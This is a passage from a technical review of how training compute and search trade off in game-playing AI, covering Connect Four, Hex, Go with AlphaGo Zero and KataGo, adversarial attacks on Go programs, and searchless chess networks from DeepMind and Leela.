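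The account fails in Oware and checkers, where larger networks play worse beyond a certain size. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. In Oware, the large networks evaluate these endings well but get worse at openings, which matter much more because even an unguided search can handle a nearly empty board. During training, the largest network first improves on early positions, then loses some of that accuracy. Neumann and Gros suspect that this happens because the correct evaluation of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, while that of an ending stays fixed. They note that games of Go and chess do not converge on a few common endings.

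The theory does not yet predict any of the slopes. It concerns errors in evaluating positions, and Neumann and Gros say that a full model connecting these errors to Elo is still missing. In the formula they take from the language-model theory, the size exponent is k − 1, which would mean no improvement with size for k between 0.8 and 1.0. So there is no way to calculate from a game's rules whether its training slope should be nearer 220 or 510.

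### The missing search slope

Calculating an exchange rate also requires the Elo gained from searching more with the same network. Neumann and Gros came close to measuring this in an appendix on inference compute. They gave fully trained Connect Four agents equal test-time compute, so a network that used ten times as much compute per simulation got a tenth of the simulations. Strength rose with network size up to a point, then stopped rising. When every agent had more compute, that point came at a larger network size. With large amounts of test-time compute, strength followed a power law in network size for all but the largest networks, with an exponent well below 0.88.

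This experiment shows how to divide a fixed test-time budget between network size and search, which is not the same as trading training for search. It does put rough limits on the search slope b, the gain from ten times the simulations. Under the fixed budget, a network ten times larger gains about 350 points from its size but loses b because it runs a tenth of the simulations. The larger networks still came out ahead, so b must be below 350 over that range, and they gained less than usual, so b must be above zero.

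Those limits leave the exchange rate almost completely open. Ten times the training compute adds 220 points, but the best network for that budget takes about 4.2 times as much compute per simulation. Returning to the old test-time compute means cutting the simulations by that factor, which loses 0.62 × b points. The exchange rate in FLOP is therefore

(220 − 0.62 × b) / b = 220/b − 0.62.

The rate is about 3 if b is 60 and about 0.5 if b is 200. For the rate to match the Hex rate of 1.18, b would have to be about 120.

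Other studies have measured the search slope in Connect Four, but on different networks. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, ran tree search with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on positions that game engines had evaluated. In Connect Four, the model's rating rose from 342 with 100 simulations to 499 with 1,000, so b was 157 and the formula gives a rate of about 0.8.

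This shortcut can be tested on Hex, where the true rate is known. The same language model gained 164 points on Hex between 100 and 500 simulations, or about 235 per tenfold increase. Dividing 510 by 235 and subtracting the illustrative 0.5 used earlier for network growth in Hex gives about 1.7, roughly 40% above the rate Jones measured. The 0.8 for Connect Four could easily be as far off.

The search slope also changes with the strength of the network. In *AlphaDDA*, Fujita (2021) tested a trained AlphaZero agent on Connect Four and found that its rating rose quickly between 5 and 20 simulations and showed no significant change from 40 onwards. In *AlphaViT* (2024), a tree search with no network kept improving up to 1,600 simulations on a large Connect Four board. The boards and opponents differed, but a good network plausibly leaves less for the search to improve.

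We therefore can't assume the Hex rate holds for another game, even one as small as Connect Four. The training slopes differ by a factor of 2.3, and the rate would carry over only if the search slopes differed by the same factor. Measuring the search slope would take fairly little compute, since Neumann and Gros have published their trained networks and these would only need to be replayed with different numbers of simulations.

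## Go: the same network with and without search

Several groups have run a trained Go network with different amounts of search, but nobody appears to have published a compute frontier for Go like the one for Hex. The Go results therefore give a good estimate of how much strength a program loses without search, but only a rough one of how much training would make up the loss.

### AlphaGo Zero's network on its own

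The best-known measurement dates from October 2017. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days on 29 million games against itself, then ran an internal tournament at 5 seconds per move. One entrant was AlphaGo Zero's network alone, playing from a single policy evaluation per move. Silver and colleagues reported these ratings:

| Program | Elo | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 4 TPUs (Google's AI chips) |
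| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | one evaluation per move |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016, and Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

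Search thus added 2,130 points, which corresponds to expected odds of 10^(2,130/400), or about 211,000 to 1. As with the largest gaps in Hex, the figure depends on the programs in between. The widest step, from Lee to Master, is 1,119 points, which already means odds of about 630 to 1, and the total could easily be off by a few hundred points. The ratings at the top of the scale look more reliable. In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11, which corresponds to a gap of 363 points, compared with 327 in the table.

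The raw network is only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, so it should score about 37% against that program. Two years earlier, DeepMind needed a search on 176 processors to play at that level. Part of the improvement came from network design rather than more training compute. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, the newer type of network added over 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

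The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't state how many simulations the rated version ran per move. During training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, and at that speed 5 seconds would allow 20,000. But that speed is for a network of 20 blocks (groups of layers), and the rated version had 40. If doubling the size halved the speed, the number is nearer 10,000. The average gain per doubling hardly depends on which is right:

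- 2,130 / log2(20,000) = 2,130 / 14.3 = 149 points
- 2,130 / log2(10,000) = 2,130 / 13.3 = 160 points

The gain averages about 500 points for every tenfold increase in search. An average over such a long range gives little information about where the gains fall. Finding that out requires testing the same network at several search budgets.

### Strength at different search budgets

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of more search in ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero. They had the final network play against itself at 800 to 25,600 simulations per move, with one side running twice as many as the other. Doubling the simulations added about 200 Elo on average.

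The player with more search won 80–90% of games as White, an advantage of roughly 250 to 400 Elo, but only 55–75% as Black, or 35 to 200 Elo. Its advantage as Black shrank almost to nothing at the largest budgets. Tian and colleagues suggest that Black hits a ceiling because White receives 7.5 bonus points for moving second. If the bonus favours White between equal players, it raises the White figure and lowers the Black one, and the gain from search is the average of the two. That average is about 220 Elo at the midpoints of both ranges. At the largest budgets, where the gain as Black is near zero, it is between 125 and 200 Elo, so the returns from search may have started to fall.

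Playing a network against itself could also exaggerate the gain, since the side with more search searches every line its opponent does. Tian and colleagues repeated the test with two different networks and again found a gain of about 200 points.

DeepMind's MuZero plays like AlphaZero, except that its search uses a learned model of the game instead of the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and then gave the finished program more time. Its strength kept rising with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training, and its curve of strength against search time matched AlphaZero's. A later summary, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), puts the gain from 0.1 to 50 seconds at more than 1,000 Elo.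 If the speed stayed constant, 50 seconds is about 400,000 simulations.

The most detailed figures are for KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang says that KataGo cut the compute needed to train a strong Go program 40-fold, and that most players who practise against an AI use it. KataGo users measure search in visits, which are roughly the same as simulations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) plots the Elo of several KataGo networks against visits. The curves are roughly straight on a logarithmic axis and similar in shape, and stronger networks have higher curves.

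The strongest network that Wang and colleagues rated played at about the level of a weak professional with one evaluation per move. Eight visits added 325 points, and 512 visits added 1,762, which put it more than 600 points above the best human player. They also give figures for an older KataGo network and a replica of AlphaZero. The table converts all the results to common units.

| Program | Range of search | Elo gained | Per doubling | Per tenfold |
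|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | 1 to 8 visits | 325 | 108 | 360 |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 8 to 512 visits | 1,437 | 240 | 796 |
| KataGo, older network | 1,600 to 80,000 visits (extrapolated) | 834 | 148 | 491 |
| AlphaZero replica | 800 to 16,000 simulations | 1,040 | 241 | 799 |
| ELF OpenGo | 800 to 25,600 simulations | – | about 200 | about 660 |
| MuZero | 0.1 to 50 seconds | over 1,000 | over 110 | over 370 |
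| AlphaGo Zero | 1 to about 20,000 simulations | 2,130 | 149 | 495 |

The KataGo rows suggest a flatter version of the S-shape that Jones found in Hex, with small gains from the first few visits, large ones up to several hundred, and smaller ones after that. The evidence is thin because the third row is extrapolated and belongs to a different network. The evidence is stronger that search adds more strength in Go than in the smaller games. In Hex, the inferred gain was 300 to 425 points per tenfold increase, and the curves levelled off within 512 nodes. In Go, most of the figures are higher, and gains continue well past 10,000 simulations.

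Nobody appears to have published such a curve for KataGo's 2026 networks, but two earlier estimates suggest that newer networks need less search to play at a superhuman level. Wang and colleagues estimated that their 2022 network was superhuman beyond 128 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for the strongest network of December 2023 at 64 visits.

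### A rough exchange rate for Go

To estimate the 2022 network's strength on a human scale, Wang and colleagues had it play the older KataGo network, which searched with 1,600 visits per move. The 2022 network used a single evaluation per move and won 27 of 3,200 games, leaving it about 823 Elo points behind. The older network is comparable to one trained for 513 V100 GPU-days, while the 2022 network took at least 15,881. About 31 times as much training was therefore far from enough to replace a search of 1,600 visits.

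One can estimate how much search the extra training replaced by reducing the older network's search from 1,600 visits until it is 823 points weaker. That leaves about 35 visits if each doubling adds 148 points, or about 150 if each adds 240. So 31 times the training replaced between 35 and 150 visits. On a logarithmic scale, 1.5 factors of ten of training replaced 1.5 to 2.2 factors of ten of search, or 1.0 to 1.5 factors of ten of search for each factor of ten of training.

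That rate is based on visits, but the newer network is larger. Wang and colleagues measured it at 33 billion FLOP per evaluation, compared with 7 billion for the older one. In FLOP, test-time compute falls by a factor of only 7 to 31, and the exchange rate is between 0.6 and 1.0, below the 1.18 that Jones measured on Hex.

This result is much weaker than Jones's. It rests on two networks that weren't chosen as the best for their training budgets, and it measures training in processor time instead of FLOP. KataGo's settings also changed during training, and later games used more search per move. Still, a rate near 1 in a game as large as Go suggests that Hex isn't an exception. Since search adds so many points in Go, a rate near 1 also implies that a tenfold increase in KataGo's training added several hundred points.

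### Ladders, life and death, and long forced sequences

Search helps so much in Go partly because a single move can determine whether large groups of stones survive, and the consequences may appear only dozens of moves later. The ladder is the simplest example. A player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one such point, the defender extends to gain another, and the attacker closes in again, so the chase runs diagonally across the board. If the path is clear, the defender loses the whole group at the edge. If one of the defender's stones is on the path, perhaps fifteen lines away, the group escapes and leaves the attacker's stones badly exposed.

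A tree search can in principle read a ladder with little computation. Each side has only one sensible move at every step, so the tree is long but narrow, and following a ladder for 40 moves takes little more than 40 simulations. Without search, a network has to judge the outcome in one evaluation. AlphaGo Zero's network had enough layers to carry information across the board, since each layer in its main stack passes information one intersection further, and even the smaller version had 39 such layers for a board 19 lines wide. But the network has to learn, from examples of who won, a calculation that a person would do step by step.

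Human beginners meet ladders in their first lessons, but networks learn them late and badly. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training than other basic tactics. Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. Its error rate fluctuated and never reached zero. It rose after each cut in the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights), then recovered. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Some errors may have survived because a search follows a ladder to the end only if the policy network gives the right moves enough probability.

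Tian and colleagues suspect that such networks memorize particular ladders instead of learning the general rule. KataGo avoids part of the problem because Wu gave its network an extra input that marks the stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, so in effect a small conventional search runs before the network does.

Questions of life and death are broader. A group is safe if it can enclose two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Whether it can do this may depend on a long sequence of forced moves. Wang and colleagues found positions in which KataGo badly misjudges this even with a large search. For most of the game, KataGo's value estimate put its chance of winning above 99%, and it often collapsed just one move before KataGo lost a huge group.

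DeepMind applied MuZero to both Go and Atari video games. In Atari, performance rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the network played well from its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this might be because MuZero's learned model is less accurate in Atari. The supplement to the journal version of *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020) compares one Go network and one Ms. Pac-Man network at different search budgets. Search improved play far more in Go, and the advantage lasted throughout training.

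In the Go training runs that DeepMind has reported, the raw network does not catch up with the same network using search. Training keeps moving the results of search into the network, but a better network also makes the search better. Extra training can bring a raw network up to the level of an older program with search. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, for example, nearly matched AlphaGo Fan but was still far weaker than AlphaGo Zero with search.

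### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Elo measures results against the opponents in the rating pool. An opponent that has studied one program for weaknesses can do far better against it than the opponent's general strength would suggest. Search protects against some of these opponents much more than others.

Wang and colleagues trained such opponents, called adversaries, against frozen copies of KataGo, the victim. Each adversary plays many games against the victim and learns only from its own moves. Its search uses the victim's policy network to predict the victim's replies. The trained adversaries beat KataGo but are poor Go players that lose to human amateurs. Amateurs lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, which Elo ratings can't represent.

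Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked the network into ending the game by passing while behind on points. After Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, a second adversary, trained with 14% of KataGo's training compute, learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capture the ring. Wu added positions of this type to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues then attacked the improved networks. They also attacked two Go programs of their own, one trained through nine rounds against new adversaries and one that used a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board.

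| Attack | Victim | Attacker's wins, by the victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | KataGo, 2022 | 100% at 1 visit; 15% at 8 |
| Ring | KataGo, 2022 | 100% at 1 visit; 97% at 4,096; 82% at 1 million; 72% at 10 million |
| Larger ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Long, thin ring | Nine rounds of defence | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Ring with a small interior | Nine rounds of defence | 42% at 65,536 |
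| Ring on a crowded board | Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 |

Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits improved its result against the original ring attack by about 460 Elo points, or 41 points per doubling. Against ordinary opponents, a doubling adds 100 to 240 points. The estimate for the ring attack relies on the 72% win rate, which comes from only 50 games, but even allowing for that, the gain is at most about 50 points per doubling. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Against the long, thin ring, three doublings added about 800 points, more than they would against an ordinary opponent.

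How much search helps depends on the weakness. A few visits show that passing loses the game at once. The ring is harder to see, probably because the same network evaluates the positions inside the search and makes the same mistake in most of them until the capture is close. Wu suggested that KataGo's type of network had learned a way of judging whether a group is alive that works locally but fails on larger groups. The vision transformer lost too, so the type of network is probably not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think the likelier cause is training by self-play, in which a program always faces an opponent with its own blind spots.

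Removing search exposes much cruder weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tried a scripted opponent that places stones at random in the outermost free part of the board. It won 45% of its games against the 2022 network playing Black without search. A network from earlier in KataGo's training lost every game to this opponent and to one that played entirely at random. With four visits per move, both networks became much harder to beat this way. A weak professional, rated about the same as the 2022 network without search, would not lose to random moves.

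Two programs on the same equal-strength curve may therefore not be equally reliable. If one has a better network and the other searches longer, they may fail in different ways and at very different rates against an opponent looking for weaknesses. The Go results suggest that the program without search would be easier to exploit, but they don't prove it, because nobody appears to have tried the same attack on two programs of equal strength. The standard attack also predicts the victim's replies from its policy alone, which gives the attacker an advantage against a victim that doesn't search.

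Extra training also has limits as a defence. After Wu added the ring positions, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. Search does make attacks take more compute to develop, because the attacker has to play its training games against a slower victim. When Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary that builds the long, thin ring, raising the victim's visits from 256 to 1,024 slightly more than quadrupled the attacker's compute.

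## Chess: DeepMind's networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations

In Go, networks that learned from their own searches still play far worse without search than with it. In chess, researchers at DeepMind instead trained networks to predict the evaluations of a conventional engine, Stockfish, which had done an enormous amount of searching in advance. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) examined how well such a network could play with no search tree. It was the first large test of replacing chess search with supervised training, in which a network learns from examples with known answers.

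### Moving the search into the training data

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. Most of the players were humans, of widely varying strength. The games contained about 530 million distinct positions. Stockfish 16 had 0.05 seconds to estimate how good each legal move in each position was. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, about 29 per position. Running them one after another would take 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

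Stockfish gives its estimates in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), which a standard formula turns into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

A one-pawn advantage in Stockfish's evaluation converts to a 59% chance of winning, and a five-pawn advantage converts to 86%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the right bin from a position and a move.

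To choose a move, the agent runs the network once for every legal move. Each run gives a probability for each bin, from which the agent calculates the move's expected winning percentage. It plays the move with the highest percentage, without searching the opponent's replies. This is the kind of searchless play that uses more compute, with about 29 evaluations per move instead of one.

The three main networks have 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters, and each trained on about 41 billion examples, or 2.7 passes through the dataset. Training the largest took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (unit of input). That is roughly 300,000 times what Jones's formula gives for perfect play on 9×9 Hex. This estimate excludes Stockfish's 24 years of computation, which also count as training compute, as AlphaZero's self-play searches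 do.

### Ratings with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues entered their agents in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

| Agent | Work per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 9M transformer | one evaluation per legal move | 2025 |
| 136M transformer | one evaluation per legal move | 2259 |
| 270M transformer | one evaluation per legal move | 2299 |
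| AlphaZero, policy only | one evaluation | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value only | one evaluation per legal move | 1992 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela, policy only | one evaluation | 2292 |
| Leela, value only | one evaluation per legal move | 2418 |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for labelling | 0.05 seconds of search per legal move | 2711 |

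The 270M network is 307 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero's value network playing the same way. It is 171 points weaker than AlphaZero with search and 412 points weaker than Stockfish, which labelled its training data. It should score about 9% against Stockfish. Stockfish's 2711 rating understates its strength because it had to spend the same 0.05 seconds on every legal move, when it normally spends most of its time on promising ones.

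Search raises the number of evaluations from one to 400 and adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. These gains average 266 and 218 points per tenfold increase in evaluations, about half the average for AlphaGo Zero. Evaluating every legal move once adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, less than a third of the gain from search.

The 270M agent chooses moves without tree search, but it doesn't save much computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that choosing a move with the agent takes 12 times as much computation as with AlphaZero's value network, which also evaluates each legal move once. With 29 legal moves, the agent therefore does as much arithmetic as about 350 AlphaZero simulations. AlphaZero with 400 simulations uses only slightly more and wins comfortably. The transformer is faster, at 57 milliseconds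 per move against 293, probably because it can evaluate all the legal moves at the same time, while a tree search must wait for earlier results. A ban on tree search would therefore weaken a developer's agent here without reducing test-time compute by much.

### The Leela network was a transformer

The Leela entrant used T82, a transformer network. Ruoss and colleagues lacked full details of its architecture. AlphaZero's network and some of Leela's other networks are convolutional.

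*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inside of T82 and describes it as a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate one square to another. Jenner and colleagues downloaded the network from Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* page, which Ruoss and colleagues also cite. The page lists only one T82 network, T82-768x15x24h. The "24h" stands for the 24 heads, which a convolutional network like AlphaZero's doesn't have. The page gives the network's dimensions under "Filters" and "Blocks", which are terms for convolutional networks, but it uses the same headings for BT3 and BT4, two later Leela transformers.

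In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) entered T82 and the Leela policy network from the DeepMind study in one tournament. They fixed the DeepMind study's network at its published rating of 2292, and T82 came out at a similar 2268. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) names another network, T78, as the project's strongest convolutional one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a convolutional Leela network of T78's size, whose policy reached a rating of only 2096.

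The networks rated 2292 and 2299 are both transformers, so their near-tie is not evidence about how convolutional networks compare with transformers. The one with fewer than half the parameters plays about as well from one evaluation as the other does from about 29. Leela's developers designed their network specifically for chess, while Ruoss and colleagues deliberately used a standard design. Later Leela networks, also without search, are stronger.

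### Elo gained from larger networks

The three DeepMind networks span a 30-fold range in size and 274 points in strength. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the gains were:

- From 9M to 136M: 234 / log10(136/9) = 234 / 1.18 = 198 points
- From 136M to 270M: 40 / log10(270/136) = 40 / 0.298 = 134 points

The slope falls by about a third, but it is unclear how far to trust this fall, because the same three networks have played in two other tournaments. The first version of the DeepMind paper reported one that had no Leela entrants and gave somewhat different ratings, which Monroe and Chalmers quote. Monroe and colleagues later ran the other. All three tournaments fixed the largest network's rating at 2299.

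| Tournament | 9M | 136M | Points per tenfold, 9M to 136M | Points per tenfold, 136M to 270M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, final version | 2025 | 2259 | 198 | 134 |
| DeepMind, first version | 2007 | 2224 | 184 | 252 |
| Monroe and colleagues | 2044 | 2257 | 181 | 141 |

Two of the three show a falling slope and one shows a rising slope. Because the second step is less than a doubling in size, an error of 10 points in one rating changes its slope by 34. The first version gives a margin of 14 points on each rating. The first step, from the 9M network to the 136M network, also made the network four times as wide and kept its eight layers, while the second, to the 270M network, increased the layers to sixteen without adding width. The final data best support a slope that falls from about 200 to about 135, but three networks are too few to establish this firmly.

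Either figure is low compared with Connect Four, where Neumann and Gros found about 350 points for ten times the parameters. Giving AlphaZero or Leela ten times the simulations also adds more points on average. All three networks trained on the same number of examples, so ten times the parameters takes roughly ten times the compute both in training and per evaluation. Ten times the simulations raises compute per move by the same factor but requires no further training. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of size, since a larger network would probably have gained more from a larger dataset as well.

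### More data, better labels and deeper networks

Ruoss and colleagues also trained many smaller networks to see what affects performance. They tested most of these on chess puzzles, which are positions with a known winning sequence. To solve a puzzle, the network has to find every move in the sequence.

With training data from 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted, meaning they memorized the examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new positions. With 100,000 games, they no longer did. Accuracy rose with the amount of data at every network size, and larger networks generally did better. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that strong play needs both a large dataset and a large network. They don't report how many Elo points ten times the data would add, so the tournament slopes show the effect of spending more training compute on larger networks, but not on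 more data.

Giving Stockfish more time to label the training positions made almost no difference. When it had 0.5 seconds per move instead of 0.05, the 9M network's puzzle accuracy fell from 84.0% to 83.3%, and its agreement with Stockfish's best move rose from 62.2% to 63.0%. A network this small, trained on a million games, apparently can't learn what the extra search finds. Jones left open whether deeper searches in training would produce better searchless players, and for small chess networks they seem not to. Nobody appears to have tried this with the 270M network.

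Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict Stockfish's best move directly, so that it could choose a move with a single evaluation. With equal numbers of training examples, it was about 250 points weaker than networks that evaluate every legal move or the positions those moves lead to. The researchers suspect that most of the gap comes from the labels, because giving only the best move discards Stockfish's evaluations of the others. Training on equal numbers of games widened the gap to 492 points, because each position supplies one best move but about 29 move evaluations.

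DeepMind's researchers also varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters constant. A deeper network can perform more steps of calculation in one evaluation, so it might in principle learn something like a search. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The 270M-parameter network already has 16 layers, so adding layers alone doesn't look like a promising way to replace tree search.

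Puzzle accuracy is an imperfect guide to playing strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) trained a strong Leela network further on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. In the DeepMind tests, the 270M network solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, even though AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger.

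Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling alone would close the gap with Stockfish, and that it may take other innovations, such as a different network design. Their ratings support this caution, because at 134 points per tenfold increase in network size, closing the 412-point gap would take a network about a thousand times larger.

### Repetition, indecision and missed tactics

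Some of the 270M agent's failures would rarely occur in a program that searches. The clearest is indecision in won positions. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took two moves or twenty. Under the conversion formula, the top bin also includes every advantage of more than about 13 pawns. In an overwhelming position, several moves may all fall into this bin, so the agent has no basis for preferring the quickest win. It also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can switch between winning plans without making progress, and each extra move is another chance for a mistake. In one game, the 9M agent chose a mate in five over a mate in three, and nothing ensured that it would follow that plan on the next move.

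Ruoss and colleagues brought search back to help the agent finish won games. When the agent gives each of its top five moves a win probability above 99%, the program checks this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation confirms it, plays the move that Stockfish ranks highest. The agent had this help when it earned its Lichess ratings. Ruoss and colleagues don't report how much it affected the ratings.

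The program also needed a workaround for repetition. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position. The program therefore assigns a 50% winning chance to any move that would complete a threefold repetition. This keeps the agent from unknowingly drawing on its next move, but it can't stop an opponent from steering towards a repetition several moves ahead. The problem comes partly from the choice of input, since the AlphaZero and Leela networks also receive earlier positions.

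Tactical blunders are harder to fix. Chess masters who reviewed the agent's games found that most of its losses to other programs each resulted from a single blunder. In one game, the agent took a pawn with its bishop, a mistake that a search a few moves deep would easily detect. The opponent advanced another pawn, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened the way for the queen to capture it.

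Sandmann and colleagues found another weakness in T82's policy by reading off the move it would choose if the network stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer already had the winning move, often a sacrifice, but later layers replaced it with a safer one. In 97% of the failed puzzles they analysed, T82's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the chosen move. An agent that evaluates each legal move can often avoid this error, which may partly explain why Leela gains 126 points by playing from its value output.

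Searchless agents may also depend heavily on familiar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, the 9M agent's Lichess rating fell from 2054 to 1539. Without a comparison with a searching program, it isn't clear how much search would have reduced the drop.

### "Grandmaster level" depends on the opponents

The 270M agent has two Lichess ratings in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. It reached 2895 in 174 games against humans and 2299 in 228 games against other programs. The 596-point difference is more than twice the gain from making the network 30 times larger. Humans rarely play programs on Lichess, so the two ratings are hard to compare.

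Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this poor calibration and the agent's weaknesses each explain part of the difference. Humans tend to resign lost positions, so the agent doesn't have to finish the game, while programs play on. Programs also exploit tactical mistakes that a human in a hurry may miss. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

The phrase "grandmaster level" is based on the 2895 rating. A LessWrong post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned it, then accepted that the agent was as good as described after the researchers replied that unpublished results supported them. The final paper limits the claim to play against humans. Miłosz and colleagues still prefer "master" and say there is too little evidence for "grandmaster", because the only substantial record against humans is in online blitz.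 Online ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings for players of equal strength, and no searchless network has played at classical time controls, where a game can last for hours.

The objection is sound, and time controls matter more for this agent than for most players. Humans have little time to calculate in blitz, but a network that evaluates each move once doesn't benefit from extra time, so its results against humans would probably get worse in slower games. The closest thing to a test by a grandmaster involves a different network, Leela. In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, Sadler recalls scoring 78% in a 101-game match against Leela playing without calculation. He estimated its strength at about 2450 to 2550, a range that includes the 2500 required for the grandmaster title, but called the estimate unreliable.

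The ratings against programs are more useful for measuring the value of search, because only that pool contains the same networks with and without tree search. In direct play, the searchless network is 412 points behind Stockfish, but comparing its 2895 rating against humans with Stockfish's 2711 against programs would wrongly suggest that it is stronger.

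## Chess: Leela networks playing from a single pass

Leela Chess Zero's developers have built a network that, with one evaluation per move, is stronger than DeepMind's 270M network and uses less than a fiftieth of the arithmetic. Monroe and colleagues measured its strength in 2026, calling it Leela-CF after its Chessformer design.

The network has 191 million parameters and predates the paper. Miłosz and colleagues found that it matches BT4, which Leela's developers described in February 2024, in every reported dimension and in puzzle accuracy. The network learned from games that another Leela network, with about 100 million parameters, had played against itself while searching 600 nodes per move. It used the same training targets as the AlphaZero loop but a fixed set of games, so training required no new searches.

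The old searches that generated the training data still count as training compute. Monroe and Chalmers give the figures for a slightly larger sister network, CF-240M, whose dataset held 500 million games of about 200 positions each. At 600 nodes per position and roughly 4 billion FLOP per node, the searches took about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Fitting the network to 15 billion of those positions took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule that a training step takes as much compute as three evaluations. The searches therefore took about 400 times as much compute as the fitting.

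### Strength and compute per move

Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament of searchless agents, with DeepMind's 270M network fixed at its published rating of 2299. The ratings have margins of error of about 40 points.

| Agent | Evaluations per move | FLOP per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy | one | 7.6 billion | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Leela-CF, value | one per legal move | 152 billion | 2466 | 97.2% |
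| DeepMind 9M | one per legal move | 14.2 billion | 2044 | 86.2% |
| DeepMind 136M | one per legal move | 215 billion | 2257 | 92.7% |
| DeepMind 270M | one per legal move | 427 billion | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Convolutional Leela, policy | one | 12.5 billion | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Convolutional Leela, value | one per legal move | 249 billion | 2168 | 92.5% |

The compute figures are based on 20 legal moves per position. Using the 29 in DeepMind's dataset would raise the figures by 45% in every row with one evaluation per legal move. A multiplication and the addition that follows it also appear to be counted as one operation, since 270 million parameters times 79 input tokens times 20 moves gives 427 billion. Counting them separately would double every figure without changing the ratios.

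Leela-CF's policy is 75 points stronger than DeepMind's largest network and uses 56 times less compute per move. Most of the difference in compute arises because DeepMind's agent needs 20 evaluations to choose a move, while the policy needs one. Each evaluation by DeepMind's agent also takes 2.8 times as much compute.

Switching Leela-CF from policy to value play adds 92 points and takes 20 times the compute, a gain of about 70 points per tenfold increase in compute. The tree searches in DeepMind's tournament gained more than 200 points per tenfold increase. Most of the extra evaluations in value play are of moves to which the policy gives a low probability.

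There is hardly any evidence about how BT4 does against people when it plays without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the network won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

### How the network connects distant squares

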